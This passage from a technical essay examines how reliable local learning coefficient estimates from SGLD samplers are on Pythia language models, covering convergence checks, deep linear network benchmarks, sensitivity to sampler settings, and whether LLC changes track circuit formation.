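The usual way to check whether a chain has settled is a loss trace, a plot of the loss along the chain, which should be level if it has. Kreer and colleagues published traces for ResNet-9, the small image network, along with the retraining score at each setting. For Pythia-14M they published retraining scores across different settings, but they show no traces for any Pythia model. They call the settings of the scaling run "fairly conservative" because fewer draws also gave interpretable results, especially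 on larger models. But interpretable results don't show that the chain converged, since a short chain can pick up strong correlations while missing weaker ones.

The compression study includes no traces either. Urdshals and colleagues got smooth LLC curves for the larger models, which suggests that the estimates are repeatable, but not that the chains settled. If every chain stops at the same early point, the errors can be large and still nearly equal from one checkpoint to the next.

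Even a level loss trace is weak evidence that the chain has converged, because steep directions affect the loss most and settle first. With the scaling run's settings, a direction of curvature 1,000 has a relaxation time of 13 steps, about a hundredth of that for a flat direction. The trace could look level after 50 steps while the chain was still spreading out in most directions.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the LLC to study delayed generalization in small networks. It recommends four to eight chains, each with 200 to 1,000 draws and a burn-in of 100 to 500 steps. It also advises reporting the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. The LLC runs on Pythia models of a billion parameters or more used the recommended number of chains, but with only 100 steps per chain and no listed burn-in.

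### Samplers on networks with known answers

The most direct way to test a sampler is to run it on a network whose learning coefficient, λ, is known. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built such a benchmark from deep linear networks, which have an exact formula for λ at their most degenerate solutions. (Jesse Hoogland also co-wrote the BIF and compression studies.) For ten 1,000 × 1,000 matrices whose product has rank 250, meaning that the output can vary in only 250 independent directions, the formula gives λ ≈ 373,000. A regular model with the same 10 million weights would have λ = 5 million.

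Lau and colleagues had also tested the LLC estimator on deep linear networks, but they compared each estimate with the lowest λ that any perfect solution of the network could have, which is only a lower limit on the λ of the weights they sampled around. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed weights with a known λ. Their networks had up to about 100 million parameters for highly degenerate solutions, but only up to about 10,000 for less degenerate ones, for which the exact calculation takes too long in larger networks.

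The comparison covered five samplers: plain SGLD, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, a version based on the Adam optimizer, and two that use momentum. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam versions stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less, and more often ranked pairs of networks in the right order. Ranking matters most in practice because researchers mainly use the LLC to compare checkpoints.

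Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to Adam because RMSProp's failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, the loss trace spikes and the estimate jumps to many times d/2, the theoretical maximum. The Adam version gets worse gradually, with no clear sign in its traces.

This could also explain the huge LLC estimate for Pythia-14M at step 90,000, which Urdshals and colleagues suspect came from unstable training. They used their largest sampling step size on that model, so the sampler may have failed in this way. Their explanation has some support, because quantization, which needs no sampler, failed at the same checkpoint. A loss trace would probably show whether the chain had diverged.

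Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried their samplers on a transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs, trained on the Pile. They estimated the LLC of single heads over training. RMSProp gave consistent curves, but plain SGLD didn't. When the step size was too large, RMSProp returned no number, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one. This supports the Pythia studies' choice of a preconditioned sampler, but it can't show that the estimates are accurate, because nobody knows the true values for that transformer.

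A sampler could pass this benchmark and still fail on a large transformer for several reasons. One is that deep linear networks have only a limited kind of degeneracy. Their λ always equals half the codimension, which is the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions, but in general half the codimension is only an upper limit on λ. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the perfect solutions are the two axes, so the codimension is 1 and the limit is ½, but λ at the origin is ¼. Transformers may well have many solutions of this kind, which no deep linear network has.

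The benchmark also starts each chain at an exact minimum of a simple regression problem, whereas a Pythia checkpoint has not yet reached a minimum. The benchmark's largest networks are about 70 times smaller than Pythia-6.9B.

The errors depended on how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD was accurate for the less degenerate solutions but underestimated the LLC for the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp and Adam versions overestimated it for the less degenerate solutions. If a language model becomes less degenerate as it trains, the sampler's error could also change and account for some of the measured rise in the LLC.

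Theory gives little assurance that the sampling converges. The usual convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from the centre, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers break this condition. The toy network with loss (ab − 1)² is an example. If each step subtracts 0.01 times the gradient, weights that start at a = b = 9 move back towards the valley, but weights that start at a = b = 12 jump to about −22, then to about 200, and keep growing in magnitude.

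Random noise will eventually carry a chain into such a region, so longer chains aren't necessarily safer. In practice, short chains stay close to the checkpoint and often give good estimates, but nobody has explained why they stay there, which Hitchcock and Hoogland describe as an open problem.

### Does the answer depend on the settings?

Urdshals and colleagues warn in an appendix that their LLC estimates may be systematically biased. Because the estimates vary with temperature, they compare only checkpoints of one model at fixed settings, and hypothesize that the temperature dependence doesn't distort these comparisons.

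That hypothesis can fail even with perfect sampling. Suppose that the loss is quadratic around two checkpoints. Checkpoint A has 100 directions with curvature 1,000, checkpoint B has 1,000 directions with curvature 1, and all other directions are exactly flat. As before, a direction of curvature h contributes ½ · h/(h + γ/nβ) to the estimate:

| γ/nβ | LLC estimate for A | LLC estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
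| 0 (the true values) | 50 | 500 |
| 1 | 50 | 250 |
| 10 | 50 | 45 |
| 100 | 45 | 5 |

B's true complexity is ten times A's, but at the LLC study's ratio of 10, B looks slightly simpler. Using the same settings for both checkpoints doesn't prevent this reversal.

The settings also explain why the LLC estimates for Pythia are only in the hundreds. A checkpoint might have a loss of about 2.5, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. If disturbing the model raised its loss to the level of guessing, an increase of 8.3, the estimate at nβ = 30 would be 30 × 8.3, or about 250. The estimate can go higher, because disturbed models can do worse than guessing, but reaching 373,000, the value for the deep linear network above, would require an average excess loss of over 12,000.

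If the true LLC of a Pythia model is in the hundreds of thousands or more, no chain at nβ = 30 could estimate it correctly, however long it ran. At nβ = 1 million, an excess loss of 0.37 would be enough to give an estimate that large. But the gradient term would be over 30,000 times stronger, so the sampler would need far smaller steps to remain stable, and the chains would take much longer to settle.

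The grokking study tested how much the sampler settings matter by estimating the LLC of one trained model many times, changing only those settings. The estimate fell linearly with log γ at several step sizes. This would be expected if the model has about the same number of directions in each tenfold range of curvature, because each tenfold increase in γ would then remove about one range's worth of directions from the estimate. At least for that model, an LLC estimate is incomplete unless γ is reported with it.

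On images, by contrast, large changes to the BIF's definition hardly affected how well it predicted retraining, as long as the chains converged. The sweep on ResNet-9 used a burn-in of 100 steps and varied two parameters in that definition, nβ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000, so the ratio γ/nβ ranged from 0.3 to 1,000. The retraining scores on Pythia-14M were less stable, but the two networks differ in many ways, so we can't tell whether the language model is more sensitive to the definition or just harder to sample.

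Traces would help here too, by showing at which settings the chains had settled. If the score on Pythia-14M varied only among settings where they hadn't, the sampler would be the likely cause. If it also varied among settings where they had, the score's definition would contribute to the variation. Kreer and colleagues say that finding a principled way to choose the settings is a central focus of their ongoing work.

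No such method seems to have appeared yet for language models. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes current practice, on models of percolation and granular materials. Its researchers tried step sizes, nβ and γ over several orders of magnitude at a few checkpoints, tuned each kind of model separately, and then checked the loss traces at every checkpoint. They leave for future work how robust this procedure is and how best to tune the settings. The procedure only finds settings at which the sampler behaves well, and these may not be the ones that best reveal what a network has learned.

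The settings for large models have, if anything, moved further apart. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues used nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000 on a 9-billion-parameter model, a γ-to-nβ ratio of 167. In Ji and colleagues' single-head runs, the ratio is 0.007. Kreer and colleagues suggest using nβ and γ to examine a network at different resolutions. That seems reasonable, but researchers would need to report results over a range of settings so that readers can see which findings hold at only one resolution.

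### Does the LLC respond to circuits?

A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out a recognisable task, such as induction. To help researchers find circuits, the LLC should change when one forms and stay fairly steady otherwise. An informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026 tested this on a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that must represent several features in two dimensions, where each feature is an input that is often zero.

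Only about a quarter of this model's 20 training runs, each from a different random seed, showed the textbook transition. In that transition, the weight matrix stays on a plateau until its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions it uses, suddenly jumps from about 1.81 to the full 2. In the runs that showed it, the LLC was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. But the features had emerged much earlier, at around step 700, and the LLC didn't detect that.

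The author then changed the sparsity of the inputs. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps only two features and doesn't have to fit in any more, so no jump occurs. Yet the LLC drifted about three times as much over training as at the standard sparsity of 0.7. The author concluded that LLC drift mostly reflects general changes during training and isn't a reliable sign that a circuit is forming.

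The result at 0.3 is a false alarm, as we would expect if the LLC doesn't specifically track circuits. But the settings could account for part of it. In this model, sparsity usually means the probability that an input is zero, so inputs are active 70% of the time at 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7. The curvature of the loss grows roughly in proportion to how often inputs are active. Directions with curvature well below the threshold γ/nβ would then contribute about 2.3 times as much to the LLC estimate at a sparsity of 0.3 as at 0.7, even if the network had learned the same thing at both.

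Urdshals and colleagues cite a more favourable study of the same toy model, in which the loss fell as the LLC rose at transitions between solutions, both in Bayesian learning and in ordinary training. The two results are compatible, since the LLC may well rise when a network moves to a more complex solution and also rise for other reasons. A researcher who already knows when a circuit formed could then use the LLC as supporting evidence, but couldn't infer from a rise in the LLC alone that a new circuit had formed.

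The same caution applies to Pythia. Its LLC rises throughout the period studied, and nobody has matched any part of the rise to a particular circuit. The evidence for the BIF is somewhat stronger, because the reward-model experiment suggests that loss covariances contain some information about how models respond to data.

A fair test of the LLC would need a control. For example, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same data, but remove repeated sequences from one copy's data. Induction heads should then form only in the other copy. If the LLC of the relevant heads rose equally in both, it would not be tracking induction. The researchers would first have to show that repeated chains agree and that the result holds over a range of γ/nβ, because otherwise the sampler or its settings could just as easily have caused a negative result.
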